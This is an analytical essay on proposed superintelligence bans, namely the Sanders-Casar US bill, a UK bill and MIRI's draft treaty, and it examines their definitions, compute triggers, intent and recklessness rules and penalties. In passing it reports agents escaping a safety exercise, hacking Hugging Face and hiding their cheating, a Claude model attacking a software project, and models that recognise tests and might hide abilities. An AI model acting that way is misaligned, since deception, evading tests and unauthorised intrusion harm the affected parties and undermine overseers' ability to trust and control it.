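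*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. It also quotes the same three companies' promises to pause or stop development if their models became too dangerous. Like the bill, those promises depend on capability, and the sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

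### The ban, the pause and the penalties

The bill uses different triggers for different duties:

| Part of the bill | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Superhuman abilities, or the ability to disempower humanity | Nobody may develop or deploy the system |
| "Precursor characteristics" | Abilities such as deceiving humans or helping to design weapons | A ban or a warning sign, depending on the account |
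| Pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops until federal rules exist |
| Charter and approval | Building or selling such "advanced" systems after the pause | The developer needs federal permission |

The compute figure, reported by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, equals the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and is a tenth of California's. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, developers would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

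The department would monitor advanced models at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve.

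The accounts differ on precursors to superintelligence. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because models can already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. A ban on any system that can deceive humans would cover today's leading models, whether or not they are superintelligent.

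Self-modification is also a matter of degree. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, points out that automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different training settings and keeps the best, is already a weak form of self-improvement. Engineers have used it for years, and few people would call the result a step towards superintelligence.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

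The first published definition is in Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under it, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. One compares the system with human cognitive performance. The other is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The comparison with humans covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities. "Exhibits" refers to what the system does in use or testing. The rest of the phrase, which resembles one in Executive Order 14110, stops a developer from escaping the ban by training a model to refuse certain tasks, because an ability still counts if a few hours of fine-tuning would remove the refusals.

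But "easily" depends on who is modifying the model and what they know. A change that takes OpenAI's engineers an afternoon may be impossible for a university group. Whether a model meets the definition can also change after release. Suppose a developer publishes a model in March that falls well short of the standard, and in June someone else publishes a cheap method that makes such models much better at long projects. The model would then meet the definition even though its developer had done nothing to it since March.

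The abilities must "match or exceed" human performance, but the summary does not specify which humans. An average adult knows little tax law, so a model could match one and still fall far short of the best tax lawyer in the country. The comparison could also be with a team, since ten specialists working together for a month can do things that none of them could do alone.

The word "match" also covers human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the most obvious objection to the wording, since Sanders described the target on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", a much higher standard. The sponsors could reply that a developer can run thousands of copies of a human-level model day and night, and that together they might outperform any human organisation. That is a serious argument for regulating human-level AI, but a law against it would be clearer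 if it used that term instead of "superintelligence".

Finally, the system must reach this standard across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The range need only be broad, so a single weakness does not exempt a system. The word "tasks" makes the test easier to meet than it would be with "domains" alone. A programming model might beat people at 500 tasks, from finding bugs to designing databases, without being much use outside software. A prosecutor could call that a broad range of tasks, though the developer would answer that those tasks all fall within one domain.

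The published bill seems to set a higher standard. Stan describes a system that "beats" human performance in "most" domains or tasks, while Cappelletti and Roll Call both write "exceeds". If these paraphrases follow the text closely, the sponsors dropped "match" and replaced "broad range" with "most", which answers much of the objection about human-level AI. But whether a system meets the "most" standard can depend on how the tester divides up the tasks. A tester who splits programming into 50 tasks and counts nursing as one will find that AI beats humans at most tasks, while one who does the reverse may not.

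In the summary, the part about disempowerment requires the ability to "plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. Ganglani suggests that a model with no general intelligence could qualify if it could design a pathogen, but a design tool does neither by itself. The Lab's vaccine model would therefore probably fall outside the definition of superintelligence. It might still have a precursor characteristic if it could help somebody design a biological weapon.

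### Whether current models already qualify

Ganglani argues that no current model meets the definition, because even the best ones fail at tasks that a competent intern can handle. But OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor would probably quote him to argue that Astra meets the "match or exceed" wording.

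Both descriptions can be accurate because the models' abilities are so uneven. A model can write a working program in minutes and then misread a simple diagram.

There is a good argument that the September 3 wording already covers the leading models of late 2026. They match or outperform most people at mathematics, programming, translation and many kinds of writing, which is a broad range by any ordinary meaning, and failing at some of an intern's tasks would not exempt them. The argument is much weaker if the comparison is with the best human experts, or if a model must outperform people at most tasks. There is no good evidence that any of these models could disempower humanity.

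### Learning of an ability after training

A capability trigger suits a rule about release better than a ban on development like this one, because a developer can test for an ability only after training has produced it. By the time a test shows that a model is superintelligent, the developer has already built it, and somebody may have copied or stolen it before the department can supervise its destruction.

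The sponsors address this by using compute as an early filter. The pause, and later the charter, apply to models at or above 10²⁵ operations, regardless of their capabilities. Officials would see the plans before training, could require tests at intervals during it, and could stop the run if capabilities rose too quickly. They would also have forecasts based on earlier, smaller models.

Such a forecast can go badly wrong, because a moderate gain in skill can produce a large jump in a test score. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated company network, which takes 20 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of its attempts. If it improves to 99% per step, a gain of less than a quarter, it will succeed in about 82%. Officials could get earlier warning by recording how many steps each model completes,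 although they would still have to guess how good the next one will be.

### When tests understate or overstate an ability

A model can do worse on a test than it would for a skilled user, because the tester may have allowed too few attempts, provided poor tools or left safeguards on. Models also commonly do better on a test than they would on the real task. They may have seen the questions during training, or the test may leave out something that makes the real task hard. For example, a model that breaks into a simulated network with no defenders may still fail to break into a bank's well-guarded network.

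A model's best performance can also be much better than its usual performance, and the September 3 summary does not specify which one counts. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant needs consistency, because even an occasional invented invoice would be unacceptable. For a catastrophic ability, the best performance matters more, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs to succeed only once. A law could reasonably use best performance for dangerous abilities and consistent performance for the general comparison with humans.

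Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a scenario in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their conduct had improved. Neither finding shows that a model deliberately hid an ability, but a model that could recognise a capability test might do so. This would be a more serious concern under a law that orders the destruction of models with high scores.

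Independent testers can reduce these errors if they have full access to the model. They can switch off safeguards, fine-tune the model on the task, give it better tools and compare its results with those of human experts under the same conditions. This is expensive, and it works only if the developer does not control the test, because a company that could be dissolved over a high score has an incentive to choose a less thorough tester.

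### Fair warning and strict liability

Due process under the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes and to be definite enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A court can strike down a law that fails either requirement as "void for vagueness".

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent crimes. The clause covered crimes that presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary form of each crime, and the law gave little guidance on how to estimate its risk or how much risk was enough. The definition of superintelligence similarly doesn't specify how to measure human performance or how many tasks are enough.

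The sponsors could point out that the Court in *Johnson* accepted that juries can apply terms like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a jury here would be judging a real model. Courts also allow vaguer wording in laws that regulate businesses, because businesses can take legal advice and ask an agency what a rule means, though courts are stricter about criminal penalties. The new department could publish a list of tests and passing scores before anybody was prosecuted. That would solve much of the notice problem, but developers could then keep their models just below the published scores.

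Requiring a guilty state of mind also helps, because a person who knows what they are doing is less likely to be surprised. But the summary specifies no mental state for building a superintelligence. Read literally, it describes strict liability, so a researcher could go to prison because a model turned out to be more capable than anyone expected.

A court would probably require prosecutors to prove that a developer knew about the abilities that made its model superintelligent, though not that it knew the legal definition. This would follow the reasoning in *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned a man whose rifle had been altered so that it could fire automatically, making it an unregistered machine gun under federal law. The man said he did not know it could do this. The statute did not specify a mental state and carried up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held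 that the government had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because the penalty was so severe.

Requiring knowledge protects a developer who is honestly surprised by what a model can do, but it also rewards one who does not test. Federal courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but prosecutors must show that the person believed the fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. A compromise would be to keep strict liability for shutdown orders and require knowledge for prison. The department could then order a superintelligent model destroyed without proving what its developers knew.

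The sponsors compare the bill's prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports a pure capability test less than it seems to, because Congress did not rely only on what a nuclear device could do. The federal ban on private atomic weapons applies to people who act "knowingly", and the Atomic Energy Act defines such a weapon partly by its "principal purpose".

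### Why punishing attempts brings intent back

The summary also includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses. A law meant to prevent superintelligence needs to cover attempts, because punishing people after they have built one may be too late. In American criminal law, an attempt normally requires an intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. The intent is required even when the completed crime can be committed without it. For example, a person who kills somebody through extreme recklessness can be guilty of murder, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

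Although the ban is based on capability, it depends on the developer's intent at the stage when the government could still prevent the harm. Suppose two companies each begin a training run of the same size, and officials stop both halfway. One company's internal plan is headed "superhuman in every field by 2028", while the other company wanted a better office assistant. The two unfinished models have the same abilities and neither is superintelligent, but only the first company has clearly attempted to build a superintelligent model.

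Evidence of that aim is sometimes easy to find. Some developers openly say they want to build superintelligence, and one start-up is called Safe Superintelligence. But the word is becoming less informative. President Trump told the United Nations in September that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", and the Commerce Department's new chip rule already uses the term for AI in general. A company that advertises "superintelligence" in its spreadsheet software may just be using the government's term for AI.

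The word "circumvent" raises the same question about the pause. A university that stops training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations because its grant has run out has done nothing wrong, but a company that stops there to avoid the pause, and then combines several such models into one product, may be circumventing it. The compute totals are the same, so a court would have to consider why each one stopped.

Congress could avoid most of this by making the preparatory step a crime in itself, for example training above 10²⁵ operations without approval. Prosecutors would need to prove that the developer knew the size of the run and lacked permission, but not what it hoped the model would become. The pause and the charter already work roughly this way, which makes them easier to enforce than the ban they are supposed to support.

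### The bill applied to the Firm

The Firm is training its general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the threshold for the pause. If the bill became law during the run, the Firm would have to stop. Its aim of medical discovery would not exempt it, although Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill would not pause all systems. The Firm could train a smaller medical model below 10²⁵ operations, or wait for the department to open and then apply for a charter.

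The permanent ban is harder to apply. Suppose the Firm finished training before the bill took effect, and its model does as well as most professionals in law, programming, medicine and finance but still misreads simple diagrams. Under the September 3 wording, the model would probably count as superintelligent because it matches humans in a broad range of domains. If it must instead exceed humans in most domains, the Firm could argue that equalling professionals is not enough, and the result would depend on which tasks are tested and who the model is compared with.

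The Firm's managers would be at greater risk of prison once they had seen the test results. Before then, they could say that they wanted a research tool and did not know it would be so capable, which would be a good defence to a prison sentence under the reasoning in *Staples*. If they kept developing the model after an evaluator told them it outperformed human experts at most tasks, they could no longer claim ignorance, and their hope of finding new medicines would no longer protect them.

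## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which combines intent, recklessness and capability

A British bill would also ban superintelligence, but it would mainly punish work that leads towards it. Prosecutors could act before a system was finished, without relying on the law of attempts. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on September 8, 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. According to *UK ASI Draft Bill*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, the group drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg.

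Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on November 13. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

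The fullest version of the bill is ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill as introduced seems to follow it closely, since the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes differs from the draft's by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". But a backbencher can introduce a bill with little more than a title and finish the text before second reading, so other details may have changed.

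### A definition based on overpowering the state

Under section 3 of the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A chatbot that helps drivers avoid speed cameras circumvents the police in a small way but does not seriously damage national security.

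The definition makes no comparison with human performance, so a court would not have to decide which humans to compare a system with or how many tasks are enough. It would exclude a model that equalled professionals at every office job if the state could still control it, but would cover a much narrower system that could take over police and military networks.

The draft bill is less clear about whether the system must act on its own. Sobel earlier proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment's definition of superintelligence, given in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The draft bill drops "autonomously", so a hacking system that a hostile army operates might qualify. A British system built to defeat another country's forces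 might also qualify, since it could probably defeat Britain's too. The ban binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence is not exempt.

Nobody can run a realistic test of whether a model could overpower an army. That is probably why the draft gives so much weight to lesser abilities that evaluators can measure.

### Section 7, word by word

In December 2025 Sobel had proposed making "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). That would have been an intent test. The draft goes further:

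| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities "designed to" develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development | Intentionally engaging in them | Life in prison |
| 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk either result | Reckless disregard of the risk | Life in prison |
| 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligence | Intentional | Life in prison |
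| 13 | Failing to take precautions that ministers prescribe | None stated, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine that ministers set |
| 14 | Work on a listed "accelerant", such as automated AI research | Intentional | Life in prison |

Section 7(1)(a) applies to a person who "intentionally" engages in certain activities. Nearly every training run is intentional, so this word excludes little beyond accidents, such as a technician starting the wrong job. The words "designed to develop" matter more, and they are ambiguous because they can refer to either a person's purpose or an object's features.

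If the bill's words refer to purpose, a company that only wants a better office assistant is not covered. Even a company that advertises its plans for "superintelligence" could say it means a brilliant scientist that obeys the law, not a system able to overpower the police. If the words refer to features, a court would consider what kind of system the training plan was likely to produce.

The word "facilitate" extends the offence to people who never train a model. It could cover a contractor that writes hacking exercises for an AI developer.

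Section 7(2) largely removes the developer's best excuse. It treats two kinds of work as designed to facilitate superintelligence, whatever the developer hoped to build. One is work on an accelerant. The other is work designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill". Ministers must list four of these:

- cybersecurity attack, meaning gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
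- human manipulation, meaning persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts
- financial resource acquisition, meaning getting enough money or credit to buy things such as infrastructure or staff
- high-risk technology development, which includes designing or procuring biological weapons and dangerous robots.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal, limited to carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise too slight to amount to meaningful control.

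Suppose a developer denies ever wanting a superintelligence, but its training program gives the model a point for every server it breaks into unaided. The prosecutor can use the program to prove that the developer wanted better hacking, and section 7(2) connects that aim to superintelligence. The offence still requires intent, but of a kind that engineers have to write into their code. A developer who wanted only better programming, and got better hacking as a side effect, has not designed its work to improve a precursor skill, so the prosecutor would need the recklessness offence.

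Under section 7(3), it is also no defence to the intent offence that the developer meant the work to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was doing it as an "adjunct to research for other purposes". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a medical purpose can make a stock of poison lawful. Sobel argues that superintelligence should be treated differently because nobody knows how to control it, so the builder's motives would not make it safer.

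### Recklessness without awareness

Under section 8, a person can be reckless only if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. They acted recklessly if they went ahead despite that risk, or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

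Under the draft, a developer who never thought about the risk can still be reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, that would be negligence, and English criminal law normally requires more for recklessness. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because recklessness required them to have been aware of the risk. The draft's test does take account of expertise, so a court would expect more from a leading AI company than from a student.

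A prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a particular training run carried a substantial risk of producing something nobody has built before. Section 8(2) therefore presumes a substantial risk if the work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. Suppose a company's previous model broke into a test network unaided in 20% of attempts, and its new one does so in 45%. If that is a material improvement, the prosecutor does not have to show how close the new model is to superintelligence.

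The draft does not make clear whether the developer can rebut this presumption. Section 8(3), on precautions, expressly allows "evidence to the contrary", but section 8(2) does not, which could mean that the presumption is final. A British court would probably still let the developer challenge it, because the penalty is up to life in prison and courts must try to read statutes consistently with human rights law, which protects the presumption of innocence.

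After establishing a substantial risk, the prosecutor must also show that the developer responded to it unreasonably. But under section 8(3), if the developer was breaching the prescribed precautions at the time and the breach was materially connected with the risk, this establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A prosecutor could therefore build a case from two sets of test results and the developer's failure to use a required data filter, without any evidence of what the managers wanted or noticed.

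Extra precautions count in the developer's favour only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence from being developed. Running the model on isolated servers or training it to obey people would not count, because these measures manage a superintelligence that already exists. The court must also consider whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. Refusing to test may not protect the developer, because failing to consider the risk can itself be reckless. This gives the bill an advantage over a ban that requires prosecutors to prove knowledge.

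Section 7(3) does not mention the recklessness offence, so a developer's good aims could still matter there. Reasonable people accept some risks for good reasons, so a company looking for cancer drugs might argue that a reasonable developer would have continued. If the drafters want good aims never to matter, they need to extend section 7(3) to cover recklessness.

### What an individual can prove

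Section 22 makes an individual guilty of a company's offence if they were partly responsible for it or took part in the work. They have a defence if they can show all three of the following:

1. They had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" contribute to an offence.
2. They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
3. They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

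This defence would probably protect a contractor who labels data for a developer, asks what the work is for and is told a convincing lie. It would not protect an engineer who wrote the hacking exercises, even if they sincerely believed the model would stay far below superintelligence, because they could have known that the work "might" contribute to superintelligence. Companies cannot use the defence at all.

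The draft also requires ministers to create a self-reporting scheme, so that people who get an unexpected result are not too afraid to report it. The scheme would protect only those who had taken prescribed measures beforehand. Ministers would have six months from Royal Assent to set it up, but the Act would come into force after three, so for up to three months a developer who reported an accident would have no guarantee against prosecution.

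### Compute as a reason to inspect

The draft contains no compute threshold, so training a model with 10²⁷ operations would not in itself be an offence. Fine-tuning a model for hacking could be one, even if the fine-tuning took only 10²¹ operations.

The draft bill treats compute as a "precursor resource" and measures it by the capacity of AI chips, not by the total operations in a training run. Ministers could designate chip suppliers and data centres as regulated providers. Designated providers would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. All providers, designated or not, would have to report any customer they suspected of committing an offence. Officials would have a reason to visit if, for example, a customer said it was forecasting the weather but rented enough chips to train a leading language model.

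This resembles how the Chemical Weapons Convention uses quantities, and the draft borrows the convention's term "challenge inspection", though no international council could block an inspection under the bill. Inspectors could test a model without the company watching, and the company could not keep the test questions to train its next model on. The register is less useful against a small group that improves an open-weight model on its own chips, and these powers would not let inspectors enter a private home.

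### Defensive security and automated research

A security company might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks and report the weaknesses. The company has designed its work to improve a cyberattack skill, so under section 7(2) it is facilitating superintelligence, and its good intentions are no defence. It could argue that the listed skill is gaining *unauthorised* access and that its clients authorise the access, but this argument is weak because the agent could do the same to a network whose owner had not agreed. Keeping an expert in charge of every attack would help the company only if the agent could not carry out the attacks without one.

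The UK's AI Security Institute could have the same problem if it fine-tuned a model on dangerous tasks to find the limits of what it can do. The draft bill lets inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a system, but contains no exemption for making it more dangerous to measure it. Britain's new law on child abuse image generators lets ministers authorise testing, and this bill needs a similar provision.

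Section 14 makes it a separate offence to work on an accelerant, which is a scientific or technological "objective" that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Ministers must list automated AI research as an accelerant, meaning research in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the work, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.

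A developer might let an agent invent training exercises overnight, train a model on them and keep whatever works. An engineer who approves the plan beforehand and reads the results afterwards has approved one stage, but perhaps not the dozens of choices in between. If each of those choices counts as a "material stage", the engineer has committed an offence that carries a life sentence.

The offence is not limited to research on powerful models, so it might cover a marine biologist who asks an agent to design and train a small program that counts plankton. The biologist's best defence is that an accelerant is the objective of "enabling" AI systems to do AI research, and the biologist only wants to count plankton. A court might accept this, but limiting the offence to research on advanced general-purpose models would be safer.

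### Accidental gains and ministerial rules

Programming and hacking draw on much the same knowledge, so a better coding assistant may also be better at hacking. A developer who improves hacking ability by accident has not committed the intent offence, but section 8(2) presumes that the work carried a substantial risk. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the developer followed the prescribed precautions.

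Section 13 describes a material improvement as a meaningful increase in a system's own capacity, as judged by an expert, and does not compare it with the best models available. If a start-up's model went from breaking into no test networks to breaking into one in 50, that could be a meaningful increase even if rival models had done far better for years. Strictly, this definition applies only to section 13. Sections 7 and 8 refer instead to section 5, which describes the skills but not how much improvement is material.

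The draft puts the Home Secretary in charge, so much would depend on how strictly they applied the precautions. These must include filtering training data, not rewarding dangerous behaviour, and identifying general abilities that carry over into precursor skills. The last of these could halt progress on ordinary coding assistants if applied strictly, or might only require developers to fill in forms if applied loosely. The draft does require a published assessment explaining why the precautions are adequate and no stricter than necessary, with a review at least every six months.

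Parliament would have limited control. Adding a new skill or accelerant would need its approval, but the precautions would take effect unless Parliament objected, even though breaking them can establish recklessness. The Bill also sets no deadline for listing the original four skills, so the Act could come into force with an empty list. Section 7(2)'s rule on skills and the presumption in section 8(2) would then have nothing to apply to.

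The draft also has some faulty cross-references. For example, the clause on fines for ignoring precautions refers to a subsection about ministers reviewing their own assessment. A parliamentary committee could easily correct these errors, but a court should not have to guess which subsection was meant in a criminal case.

A court could fine a company convicted of one of the main offences £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It would also have to order relevant models, data and hardware forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Judges would consider a person's seniority and any steps they took to reduce the risk. Still, it is hard to justify the same maximum penalty for someone who wanted to build a superintelligence and someone who carelessly skipped a data filter.

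### The government's response

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It said a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went further at the Labour Party conference and said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that the country lacks the necessary energy and data centres, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

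John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other material, its owners can sue them, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright is therefore a poor substitute for this bill, because a company that can afford the licences could lawfully train a model of any ability.

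The point about data centres is better, but it doesn't account for research. Under section 38, activities take place in Britain if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. The bill could therefore apply if Google DeepMind's staff in London designed and directed a training run on chips in the United States.

### Supporters and critics

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. More than 125 lawmakers support ControlAI's wider campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026).

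Many of the arguments were already made in January 2026, when the House of Lords debated an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones replied that this cannot work for a system more intelligent than its regulator, because people would already have lost control of it. If such a system is possible, he is right that the law has to apply during development.

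Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham worried that if Western countries stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build a superintelligence first, since it would take fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide. Al-Qaeda seems unlikely to manage this, because training a leading model currently takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but the concern is more serious for a rival state. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) also argues that concerns about AI safety are being misdirected in ways likely to leave Britain more vulnerable.

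The bill's supporters accept that a British ban would not be enough. It would not cover work done wholly abroad, so a developer could avoid it by moving. The draft would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, but Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not produce one by itself. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to work on a global code for AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain will need the support of the United States and China.

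The inspection powers might be useful even without a treaty. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. Parliament could give it a legal right to test models developed in Britain without adopting the rest of the bill.

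### The bill applied to the Firm and the Lab

Assume that the Firm and the Lab both work in Britain.

The Firm would not break the law by using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but its data centre might have to record them along with the Firm's stated purpose, medical discovery. The intent offence would apply only if the Firm also set out to improve a precursor skill, for example by training the model to break into computer networks unaided, and its medical aim would then be no defence.

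Recklessness is the greater danger for the Firm. A general-purpose model of this size will probably be better at hacking or persuasion than the Firm's previous model, so a court would presume a substantial risk. If the Firm had followed the precautions and taken its test results seriously, the prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. If it had skipped the data filtering, it would be at serious risk of conviction. With revenue of $2 billion, the Firm could be fined up to $200 million, plus about $274,000 a day if the offence continued. It might also lose the model. If the Firm let AI agents choose and run its training experiments, it could be guilty under section 14 even if the model never improved.

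The Lab's vaccine model is probably outside the bill as long as scientists choose the target, judge the designs and run the experiments. The model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but it could not do so "independently". This leaves a gap in the bill, because a terrorist with some training in biology would not need a model that works independently.

If the Lab connects the model to an agent that picks its own targets and orders DNA from a supplier, the combined system might be able to design or procure a biological weapon with almost no human involvement. The intent offence probably still would not apply, because the Lab designed the system to make vaccines. But a material improvement in the system's ability to design or procure such a weapon would raise the presumption of a substantial risk, and the Lab would have to explain why a vaccine project was not a step towards a system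 that could overpower the state. It would have a good answer if the court allowed it to rebut the presumption.

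## A draft treaty that infers the aim from the compute

The UK bill would let a court presume a risk of superintelligence from a model's test results. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would instead let other states presume that a developer is aiming for superintelligence if its training run is too large and nobody has authorised it.

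Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) believe that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress and others had asked for concrete proposals. No government has taken up the draft, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as only one example of such an agreement.

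### What the presumption adds

Under Article I, states that join agree not to develop or "seek to develop" superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The ban on seeking depends on intent, so a government accused of breaking it could reply that it was only trying to build a better translation service, and other governments would struggle to prove otherwise.

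Article II(2)(a) avoids that argument. AI development that breaks the training limits, and that the coalition's technical body has not explicitly authorised, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accuser has to prove the size of the run and the lack of authorisation, but not anyone's intent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspector compares the quantity of a chemical with the purpose its holder claims.

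Training above the limits already violates Article IV, but the presumption also makes it a breach of the treaty's central promise. Article XII allows "protective actions" against dangerous AI development, and bases them on the right of self-defence, including pre-emptive action. Under Article XV, a state that has left the treaty can still face such actions if there is credible evidence of "activities aimed at" superintelligence.

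Suppose a country withdraws from the treaty and builds a large data centre. Satellite images and chip purchases suggest that it is training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Its former partners have no evidence of what the model is for, but they can argue that the treaty's definition infers the aim from the size of the run. The country would answer that a definition in a treaty it has left does not bind it. Its former partners could use a mistaken estimate of compute to justify sabotage or an attack, so the stakes are much higher than in a dispute over a fine.

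### Whether anyone can rebut it

A provider can rebut the EU's presumption about models above 10²⁵ operations by showing that its model is weaker than expected. Article II has no similar clause, and "shall be assumed" leaves little room to imply one. The best reading is that Article II's presumption is conclusive, so a developer's actual aim makes no legal difference.

An accused state can still dispute the underlying facts. Under Article XI, it must acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It could show that the training run was smaller than it looked, or that the technical body had approved it. If that fails, the Executive Council can decide whether there was a violation. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself.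 A finding against any other state would depend on the two agreeing.

The presumption would cause more trouble in a criminal court. The treaty binds states, which would have to pass their own laws against prohibited training. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because jurors might have treated the presumption as conclusive when the prosecution has to prove intent. As with attempts under the Sanders and Casar bill, Congress could avoid the problem by making the unauthorised training itself the crime.

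The presumption also works in only one direction, so keeping training runs under the limits doesn't exempt a company that openly wants superintelligence. Its state must still prevent it from pursuing that goal, but the accuser would need ordinary evidence of the aim, such as plans and messages.

### The limits and the arithmetic of 16 chips

The draft has three limits on training and one on hardware:

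| Limit | What it applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | A training run | Needs approval and monitoring above this level |
| 10²³ operations | Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the treaty | Prohibited above this level |
| 10²⁴ operations | A training run | Prohibited above this level |
| 16 H100-equivalents, in speed or memory | A group of connected chips, or chips in one place | Must be in a declared, monitored facility above this size |

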